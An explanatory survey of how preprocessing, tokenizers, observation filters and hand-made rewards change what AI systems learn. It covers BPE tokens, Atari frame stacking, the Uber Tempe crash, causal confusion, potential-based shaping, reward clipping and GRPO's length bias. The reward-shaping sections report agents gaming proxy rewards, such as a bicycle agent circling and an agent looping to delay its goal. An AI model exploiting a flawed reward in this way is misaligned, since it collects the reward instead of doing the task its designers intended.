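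Researchers found a natural experiment in BPE, which adds tokens one at a time, in effect ranking them, and stops at a size the engineer has chosen. If the limit is 32,000 tokens, the last string to make the list gets its own token and the next one stays in two pieces, even though the two are about equally common. Social scientists use the same idea, called a regression discontinuity design, to compare students just above and just below the pass mark of an exam.

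Lesci and colleagues ran BPE past the limit to find out which strings would have come next. They took strings in a window of 5,000 ranks around the cutoff and recorded the average log-probability Y that a trained model gave to each string's characters. Then they fitted

Y = f(k) + ψW

where k is the string's rank, f is a straight line, and W is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the others. The line accounts for the gradual change with rank, and ψ is the sudden jump at the cutoff.

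In a model with 57 million parameters, the log-probability was −7.72 for strings with their own token and −10.60 for strings without one. The difference of 2.88 means having a token made the same characters more than 17 times as probable.

Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfect model would give a string the same probability whether it is encoded as one token or two. An untrained model that gives every token a probability of 1/32,000 would give the string 1/32,000 as one token but (1/32,000)² as two, a gap in log-probability of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. Most of this gap disappeared in the first 2,000 training steps, but it then slowly widened again while the model's overall predictions improved.

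The gap was smaller in larger models. At 850 million parameters it was about 1, a factor of 2.7, but that was only slightly smaller than at 340 million. Commercial models are far larger, so these experiments can't establish whether the gap persists in them. The experiments also cover mainly English and only strings near the cutoff. Such strings are fairly rare, so even a gap this large may have little effect on an average such as bits-per-byte. It could matter more for languages whose words a shared vocabulary splits into many pieces.

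### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

*TokSuite* tests the effect of a whole tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with about a billion parameters each, not counting embeddings. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The main test starts from 40 easy questions, such as the capital of France, that most of the models answered correctly. Native speakers translated these questions and altered them in ways that occur in real use. They typed Turkish on an English keyboard, added or dropped optional accents, made spelling mistakes and swapped letters for identical-looking ones from other alphabets. Smaller tests covered arithmetic and scientific notation.

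The score is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses. A fall from 80 to 60 percent, for example, counts as a loss of 25 percent. These are the results for five of the tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Typos and other noise, other languages | Formulas in LaTeX code | Average over all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 18% | 21% | 17% |
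| ByT5 (single bytes) | 4% | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 24% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2 | 11% | 24% | 17% | 26% |
| Tekken | 18% | 21% | 27% | 27% |

Processing text as bytes helped most with misspelled English. A typo changes only one or two bytes but can make a subword tokenizer split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Llama 3.2's tokenizer, for instance, splits the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days) into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı" when the space is missing. Yet the byte-level model's average loss was no smaller than that of three models with ordinary tokenizers, so direct access to characters does not solve the problem in general.

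TokenMonster did best with only 32,000 tokens, chosen from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it did so because it limits the ways to tokenize the same word, for example with and without a capital letter. But its model did worse on the unaltered questions. The other 13 models all lost between 22 and 27 percent on average, so most of the loss occurred regardless of the tokenizer.

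Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of text varied, from about 100 gigabytes for ByT5's tokenizer to 471 for Gemma-2's. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness. But they could not attribute those differences to single design choices, because real tokenizers differ in many ways at once.

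### How much text fits in a window

A tokenizer also determines how much text a model can use at once. Fesharaki and colleagues found that, across the tokenizers they tried, a 128-token window of Wikipedia text reliably contained 3 to 5 characters per token, or roughly 380 to 640 characters in total. A byte-level model with 128 positions would have at most 128 characters.

The word "reliably" matters because tokenizers with the same average token length can fit different amounts of text into the same 128-token window. If every token had four characters, the window would always hold 512 characters. Another tokenizer might also average four characters per token but split rare names and code into single characters. A window full of such text would hold little more than 128 characters.

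Fesharaki and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for Markov sources. Suppose that a window of tokens contains fewer than s characters with probability ε. Then the best predictor using that window has a loss per character at most

ε × log₂(vocabulary size) / (average token length)

above that of the best predictor using the last s characters. With 32,000 tokens that average four characters, and ε = 0.01, the penalty is at most 0.01 × 15/4, or about 0.04 bits per character. The guarantee concerns the best possible predictor, and a trained transformer may do worse.

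A model cannot learn to recover text that falls outside the window, though developers can lengthen the window by using more computation.

### Digit groups and arithmetic

In 2024, Singh and Strouse studied how digit grouping affects arithmetic in the leading models of the time, in *Tokenization counts*. An addition problem that Zheng and colleagues used a year later shows why the direction of grouping might matter:

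| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| Second number | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
| Sum | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each group in the sum depends only on the two groups above it and a carry. For example, 913 + 482 = 1,395, so the group is 395 and the 1 is carried. When digits are grouped from the left, the sum's extra digit shifts every group by one place. The group 693 then depends on digits from both the first and the second groups above.

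Zheng and colleagues changed only how the digits in the question were grouped into tokens, without retraining the model. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. The digits were the same both times, so poor grouping had caused over half of the model's original errors.

A larger, newer model multiplies well with its usual tokenizer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had models multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. After ten worked examples, Qwen3.5-397B was right 90.6 percent of the time. Grouping the digits differently could therefore add at most 9.4 points on this task. It might still matter for much longer numbers, but people can use a calculator for those.

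### What scale, reasoning and tools can fix

Larger models are better at spelling. In tests by Larni and colleagues with four worked examples in the prompt, the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters gave the right length for 69.8 percent of strings, compared with 88.0 percent for the 9-billion model and 95.8 percent for the 27-billion model. Size improved robustness much less. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the same tokenizer, and the average performance loss on altered questions was 26 percent at 300 million parameters, 26 percent at 1 billion and 22 percent at 7 billion. Larger commercial-scale models, trained for far longer, were only modestly better.

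Step-by-step reasoning can let a model recover the letters its tokenizer hides. If the model first writes a word with spaces between its letters, each letter becomes a separate token that it can read back and count. In *SyntaxBench*, models gave the correct length of English words with six or more tokens 75 percent of the time with reasoning and 46.2 percent without, although the two groups of models only partly overlapped.

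Reasoning sometimes made results worse. When given four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B correctly judged whether a string was a palindrome 95.2 percent of the time without reasoning and 88.6 percent with it. Without examples, reasoning raised its accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 percent.

Every model that Larni and colleagues tested did badly at copying the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best score with four examples was 6.75 percent, by GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning. A byte-level model would also have to keep count over thousands of characters, so the tokenizer may not be the main obstacle. The tested models had no tools, and they did not include the much larger commercial models.

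A short program does this task perfectly, as it does any exact counting, spelling or arithmetic. Uzan and Pinter mention running code as a remedy, and Larni and colleagues recommend it for tasks that involve long counts. Running code works even if the model has never learned how a token is spelled, because the model only has to copy the token into the program, and the tokenizer software turns it back into letters. Copying can fail for the few tokens that almost never appeared in the model's training data.

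Tools help only when a model detects that it needs one. They don't change the probability the model assigns to a word that lacks its own token, or how well it interprets a misspelled question. They also can't restore what a lossy step has removed, such as decorative lettering.

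## Observation filters that make different situations look the same

A language model with a lossless tokenizer can still infer what the tokenizer hides from clues in the text. An agent acting in an environment may have no such clues, because two situations that call for different actions can produce the same observation. More training doesn't help the agent tell them apart, but memory sometimes does, because the earlier observations may have differed.

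### One observation, two states

Reinforcement learning theory usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, and rules under which the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent receives the current state, so it can act optimally without remembering anything. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation, which may be the same for several states.

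A small example by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, shows how much this can matter. There are two states and two actions:

| State | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lose 1 point, stay in state 1 | Gain 1 point, move to state 2 |
| 2 | Gain 1 point, move to state 1 | Lose 1 point, stay in state 2 |

An agent that receives the state chooses B in state 1 and A in state 2, and gains a point at every step. If both states produce the same observation, an agent without memory has to treat them alike. If it always chooses A, it gains at most one point before it reaches state 1, where choosing A loses a point at every step from then on. Always choosing B fails in the same way in state 2.

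With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are as follows:

| Agent | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Receives the state | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| No memory, always the same action | 1 − 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −8 at best |
| No memory, flips a coin | 0 on average |
| Remembers its last action and alternates | −1 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 8 at worst |

Multiplying all the points by 1,000 also multiplies the losses by 1,000, so confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Singh and colleagues see no general reason to expect performance to decline gently as more of the state is hidden. They also mention evidence that agents can do well on particular problems by treating their sensor readings as the full state.

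Memory works here because the agent's last action and the rules determine which state comes next. If the environment picked each state at random, remembering the past would be useless.

### What the standard Atari setup changes

The Atari games that Mnih and colleagues used are a good place to look for this problem, because researchers have applied much the same filters to them for over a decade. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) compares the usual setup with the mathematics that researchers use to describe their algorithms. Several steps come between the game and the agent, so treating each screen as a state and the game software as the rule for the next state leaves out part of the setup.

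The software repeats each action the agent chooses for four frames. It then merges the last two of those frames into one image, keeping the brighter value at each pixel, and gives the network a stack of the four most recent merged images. After 16 frames, the stack contains the merged images of frames 3 and 4, 7 and 8, 11 and 12, and 15 and 16, and the other eight frames are left out.

Repeating actions changes which policies are possible, because the agent can't react between decisions. Each step in the mathematical problem covers four steps of the game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that repeating actions makes learning simpler and the software faster.

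The merging step recovers objects that a game draws only in every other frame. Games could do this without visible flicker because the image on a 1970s television faded slowly. If a bullet appears only in odd-numbered frames, an agent that receives frames 4, 8, 12 and 16 never observes it, but merging frames 3 and 4 restores it. Merging can also lose information, because it keeps the maximum of each pixel's two values. If a dark object appears against a bright background in only one of the two frames, the merged image shows only the background.

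Stacking gives the network a short memory, which is usually enough to detect whether a ball is rising or falling. The stack covers only about a quarter of a second, so it omits anything that left the screen earlier. The full history of observations and actions would solve this in theory, but Castro notes that agents don't receive it in practice.

Castro therefore describes the games as a POMDP, and merging and stacking as ways of coping with partial observability. To test how much these choices matter, Castro trained DQN, the algorithm Mnih and colleagues introduced, on five games, varying how many frames each action was repeated for and how many frames were stacked, with five training runs per setting. Castro reports a "big impact" on performance in the learning curves. The stacking results are better evidence of partial observability than the action-repeat results, since acting more or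 less often could change the score even if the agent received the complete state.

A good score doesn't prove that the observations are sufficient either. The original games contain no randomness, so an agent can memorize a successful sequence of actions without using the screen. Machado and colleagues recommend making the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one, which disrupts a memorized sequence. The game software now does this by default with probability 0.25.

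### Ending an episode when the player loses a life

Many Atari games give the player several lives. Some researchers end the training episode when the agent loses a life, while others let it continue until the game is over. This choice changes what the agent learns about the future but not what appears on the screen.

DQN learns to estimate the value of each action. After an action that earns reward r, it adjusts its estimate towards

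r + γ × (estimated value of the best next action)

if the episode continues, and towards r alone if it ends. Suppose an action earns 1 point but costs a life, and the agent could still earn a discounted 20 points with its remaining lives. With γ = 0.99, the action is worth 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8 if the episode continues, but only 1 if it ends there.

*Observe and Look Further* (2018) notes that ending episodes this way makes agents averse to risk. That is often useful. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) trained DQN with and without this rule on two games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, scores rose much faster when a lost life ended the episode. The agent trained without the rule caught up about halfway through training, but its scores varied more. In Seaquest, a more complex game, the rule gave significantly better scores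 throughout.

Roderick and colleagues find it hard to imagine a game in which losing a life would be the best move, but they point out a mathematical problem with ending the episode when a life is lost. If the agent loses a life in Breakout after destroying most of the bricks, the next episode starts with few bricks left. The starting states then depend on the agent's policy, whereas the theory assumes a fixed distribution. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software library for such experiments, adds that the rule helps in some simpler games but hurts in others, because the agent can't learn what really happens after it loses a life.

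Common libraries handle this choice differently. These are the defaults that Castro lists:

| Default setting | Gymnasium | Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL | Dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray screen of 84 by 84 pixels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum of the last two frames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Episode ends when a life is lost | No | Yes | No |

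Two researchers who run the same algorithm on the same game may therefore be solving different problems without realizing it. Castro found that the setting for lost lives also had a large effect on DQN's performance. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested a milder version of this setting, in which the game carries on but the agent's training data marks each lost life as an ending. It concluded that researchers can't validly compare results obtained with and without this signal.

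### The Tempe crash

Discarding the past can also have serious consequences outside games. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

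The software sorted detected objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It then predicted each object's path from its previous positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes three rules that limited these predictions:

- When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history to predict its path.
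- Objects classed as "other" had no goal. The software treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.
- Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, although the software could predict their path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following timeline:

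| Seconds before impact | Class | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
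| 1.5 | Other | Static and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

A single position can't show that someone is walking across the road, just as a single Atari image can't show which way a ball is moving. The sensors had been detecting the woman all along, but each time the class changed, the path predictor had to start again from one position. It then couldn't distinguish someone crossing the road from an object standing still. The goals caused a separate error. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had some history to use but still predicted that she would move along the lane.

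When the software finally recognized the danger, another rule delayed its response. Engineers had limited its braking to 7 meters per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 meters per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. After the delay, if braking within the limits still could not prevent the crash, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

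A rough calculation suggests that the poor predictions mattered more than the one-second delay. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 meters away and could have stopped in about 42 meters within its own braking limits. At 1.2 seconds, it had only about 22 meters left. Even if it had started braking immediately, it would have hit at roughly 35 miles per hour under those limits, compared with the actual 39.

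These were hand-written rules applied to the perception system's output, not filters set before training, so the crash is not direct evidence about fixed preprocessing as defined earlier. It does show how later software can fail when a rule discards information the sensors have already collected.

Human oversight also failed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. She looked down for most of the last six seconds and looked up only about one second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

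The investigators blamed Uber for poor risk management and poor supervision of its operators. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The investigators also cited the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing as contributing factors.

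Uber should have expected pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators trained for such encounters and told investigators they saw them routinely.

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's tracking history after reclassifying it and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 meters per second cubed. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Each car again had two operators, and a camera warned the one in the driver's seat after several seconds of looking away. Uber limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour.

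Uber ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking in time to avoid her. This version had other changes, including some that made it recognize her correctly, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history alone would have helped.

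The NTSB (2019) also asked the federal road safety agency to require companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to submit safety reports, and to evaluate those reports. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply for permission before such tests and to include in their applications a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

### When hiding an input helps

Giving a system more information can also make it worse, especially in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In the simplest version, behavioral cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from each observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking from the light. When it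 drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. If the dashboard is hidden during training, the network has to learn from the view of the road.

This mistake, called causal confusion, is hard to notice in the recordings. Suppose a driver brakes five times in 1,000 frames and holds the brake for a while each time. The driver's action changes only ten times, so a rule that always repeats the previous action is right about 99 percent of the time. But a car controlled by that rule would never start to brake.

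de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the observations in several simulated tasks. In Atari games, they printed it as a small number in a corner of the screen. Networks that received this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well or failed completely. In Pong, the extra number lowered the prediction error on recordings held back from training, but the network scored worse when it played.

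They also point to a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. Two networks with the same architecture learned to drive, one of them with information about the car's own past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
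| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the expert better but drove worse on all three measures. The numbers of interventions and collisions varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

An engineer who knows which input is misleading can remove it. De Haan and colleagues wanted the system to find such inputs itself. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, then let it act with different subsets and measured the rewards. In two simple control tasks, this method identified the right inputs after tens of trial episodes. For Pong, they first compressed each screen into 30 numbers, which allows over a billion subsets. Instead of testing every subset, they estimated separately how much each number helped or hurt. The resulting network performed as well as one that used the same compression but had never received the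 misleading number.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that this success came in tasks where the researchers had added the misleading input themselves. It addresses agents that learn to repeat their last action, using a method that needs only recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead varies the starting state to find misleading inputs. In a simple balancing task, hiding those inputs worked nearly as well as having a person remove them. *GABRIL* (2025) keeps all inputs and uses records of where people looked to guide the network's attention.

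Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some attribute these failures to covariate shift, in which an agent's own actions lead it into situations that are rare in the recordings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" under either name. In the earlier work it surveyed, the only remedy shown to work for more than one form of the problem was asking an expert for corrections while the agent acts, which is expensive.

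The driving experiment and the Tempe crash involve different kinds of history, which is why they seem to support opposite conclusions about whether to keep it. The network in the driving experiment received its own car's past positions, which let it guess what the expert had just been doing. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's past positions, which it needed to predict where she was going. An engineer who removes all history to prevent that kind of guessing may also remove the information a system needs to predict other people's movements.

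## Do hand-made rewards change what a system pursues?

Some hand-made rewards only speed up learning. Others lead the agent to collect the added reward instead of doing the task.

A simulated bicycle became the standard example. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. About half of each circle leads toward the goal, so the agent was rewarded on that half and was not punished on the other.

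### Bonuses that cancel out

Klassen illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal after the last one. Each move between positions costs 1 point, and the move into the goal earns 100. If an engineer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward move between positions, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still costs 1. The agent then gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, so it can always score higher by delaying the goal.

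Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of bonus that avoids this. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, gives the goal 9 as well, and sets γ to 1. A step forward now earns a bonus of 3 and a step back costs an extra 3. These are the totals for an agent that starts at the first position:

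| Route | Task reward alone | With a bonus for forward moves only | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps forward and back, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potential-based bonus adds 9 points to every route, so the direct one remains the best. The forward-only bonus reverses the order.

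The same cancellation happens in general. Over three steps, from state s₀ to state s₃, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so after n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded, and the agent continues forever. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Since this is true of every path, it is also true on average when the environment is random. Every policy's expected total changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best and nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

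If the formula omits the discount factor γ, an agent can gain reward by moving in a loop. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back. With γ in the formula, the first move earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. The second earns 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, which is discounted to −2.7 because it comes a step later, so the loop earns nothing in total. With the plain difference in potential, the first move would earn 3 and the second −3, again discounted to −2.7, so the agent would gain 0.3 points from the loop.

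The bonus can also affect which ending the agent prefers. If the task stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and the agent can influence it through where and when it finishes. Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes the problem. Without discounting, any value works if all endings share it, which is why Klassen can give the goal a potential of 9. If instead one ending is worth 10 points and has potential 0, while another is worth 5 and has potential 8, then with γ = 1 the bonus makes the worse ending score higher, 13 points to 10.

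Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change that does not have this form can make a worse policy optimal, except multiplying the task's reward by a positive number. According to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, this result assumes that the rules for moving between states can be chosen freely. A bonus of another kind is therefore unsafe in some environment, but may be harmless in a particular one. In Klassen's example, a forward-only bonus of 1.5 would be harmless. A step forward would earn 0.5 and a step back would lose 1, so going back and forth would still lose points. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theory by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task.

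### Faster learning toward the same goal

A potential-based bonus can still make learning much easier. The ideal potential of a state is the most reward the agent can expect from there on. With that potential, the best action in every state has a value of zero and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

Nobody knows these values before solving the task, but a rough estimate can help. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which an agent lost 1 point per step and each move succeeded with probability 0.8, otherwise going in a random direction. They estimated that an agent makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step, so a cell 8 moves from the goal has a potential of −8/0.8 = −10. Agents given a bonus based on this estimate learned faster than agents without one, and so did agents given only half the bonus.

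Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 why such a bonus affects learning but not the goal. Like DQN, many agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives the bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with every estimate higher by Φ(s). Write Q̂ for the first agent's estimates, so that the second agent's are Q = Q̂ + Φ. After a reward r, the second agent corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

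r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) = r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q̂(s′, ·) − Q̂(s, a)

The right-hand side is the first agent's error, including its bonus. Given the same experience, both agents make the same corrections, and their estimates always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it cannot affect which action looks best. The potential is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about how good each state is, which the agent corrects as it learns.

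The theorem guarantees that the best policy is unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy in the time available. A badly chosen potential gives the agent a bad first guess, and an agent that stops learning too early may still be acting on it.

More training therefore helps distinguish a change in goals from a change in learning speed. If a bonus affects only speed, agents trained with and without it should become more alike as they approach the best policy. The agents will instead differ more consistently with further training if the bonus changes which policy earns the most reward.

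### Why engineers use other bonuses

Engineers often use bonuses that are not potential-based, partly because it is easier to reward an agent for touching a ball or picking up a key than to assign a sensible number to every state of the game. Another reason is that a potential-based bonus acts like a first guess, which may fade before the agent has learned much, while an ordinary bonus keeps encouraging the behavior throughout training.

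Sometimes the engineer wants to change the goal. Someone training a self-driving car may subtract points for hard braking because passengers dislike it. A potential-based penalty would not work for this, since it could not make a smooth driver score better than a rough one over a whole trip. The braking penalty has to be part of the task, and the engineer has to decide how to weigh comfort against speed and safety.

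Hand-made rewards are often flawed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple checks for faults in a reward. They applied the checks to rewards from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of those rewards.

### What clipping does to an Atari agent

Mnih and colleagues clipped every positive Atari reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, which changes the agent's goal. Suppose one strategy earns 100 points every ten steps and another earns 1 point at every step. Over 100 steps, the first earns 1,000 points and the second 100. After clipping, the first is worth 10 and the second 100, so training favors the strategy with a tenth of the score. When rewards are positive whole numbers, clipping trains the agent to maximize the number of rewards it receives instead of their total.

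van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, wanted to remove clipping without losing its benefits. A network learns by adjusting its parameters in proportion to its errors, and the errors depend on the size of the rewards. Without clipping, the typical size of these adjustments differed between games by a factor of more than a million. No single learning rate could suit them all.

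Their method, Pop-Art, rescales the numbers the network has to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and spread σ of these targets and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. Whenever it updates μ and σ, it also adjusts the network's last layer to keep the final predictions the same. For example, if μ is 0, σ is 10 and the network outputs 2, the predicted value is 20. If a large reward raises σ to 100, Pop-Art changes the output to 0.2, and the predicted value is still 20. An action worth 100 points therefore remains 100 times as valuable as one worth 1 point, but the network never has to work with very large numbers.

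van Hasselt and colleagues compared clipping with Pop-Art on 57 games, using an improved version of Mnih and colleagues' DQN. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the player eats pellets and can sometimes eat ghosts for many more points, the clipped agent treated the two as equally valuable. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. This is good evidence that clipping had changed what the agent pursued, because the game and the basic learning algorithm were the same.

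Removing clipping did not always raise the score. In *Time Pilot*, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot down a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy earned more in the long run. van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the discount factor was partly responsible. Both agents used γ = 0.99, which gives little weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away, so the Pop-Art agent pursued the real points but mainly those it could get soon.

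Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score, relative to human play, was only 0.4 percentage points in Pop-Art's favor, while the mean difference was 34 points because a few games improved enormously. Clipping was a reasonable shortcut for Atari as a whole, even though it gave the agent the wrong goal in some games. This was obvious from watching the agents play *Ms. Pac-Man*, but an average over many games would have hidden it.

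### Why long wrong answers cost less

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

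The original algorithm also divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this introduces a bias. Suppose a group has two correct answers and two wrong ones, and one of each kind is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it replaces the answer's length with a constant, here 1,000:

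| Answer | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

Under GRPO, a token in the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that a token in the short one gets. Training therefore pushes the model toward short correct answers and long wrong ones. The smaller numbers in the last column don't matter, because developers can offset them with a higher learning rate.

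The intended reward does not depend on length, but in practice the division replaces it with one that does. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so giving every token the weight −0.001 has the same effect as giving the whole answer a reward of −0.001. The division would not affect a model that answers every question correctly, since all its advantages would be zero. The bias matters for questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

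Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics using both versions. With GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, they grew much less and wrong answers were substantially shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same performance trends with the corrected version as with the original. The division therefore seems to mainly affect the length of the model's answers rather than their accuracy.

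Part of the growth in the length of DeepSeek's answers, which many researchers had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reflect, may have come from code that divides by answer length. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source programs for PPO, an older algorithm whose mathematical definition does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every piece of text has the same length.

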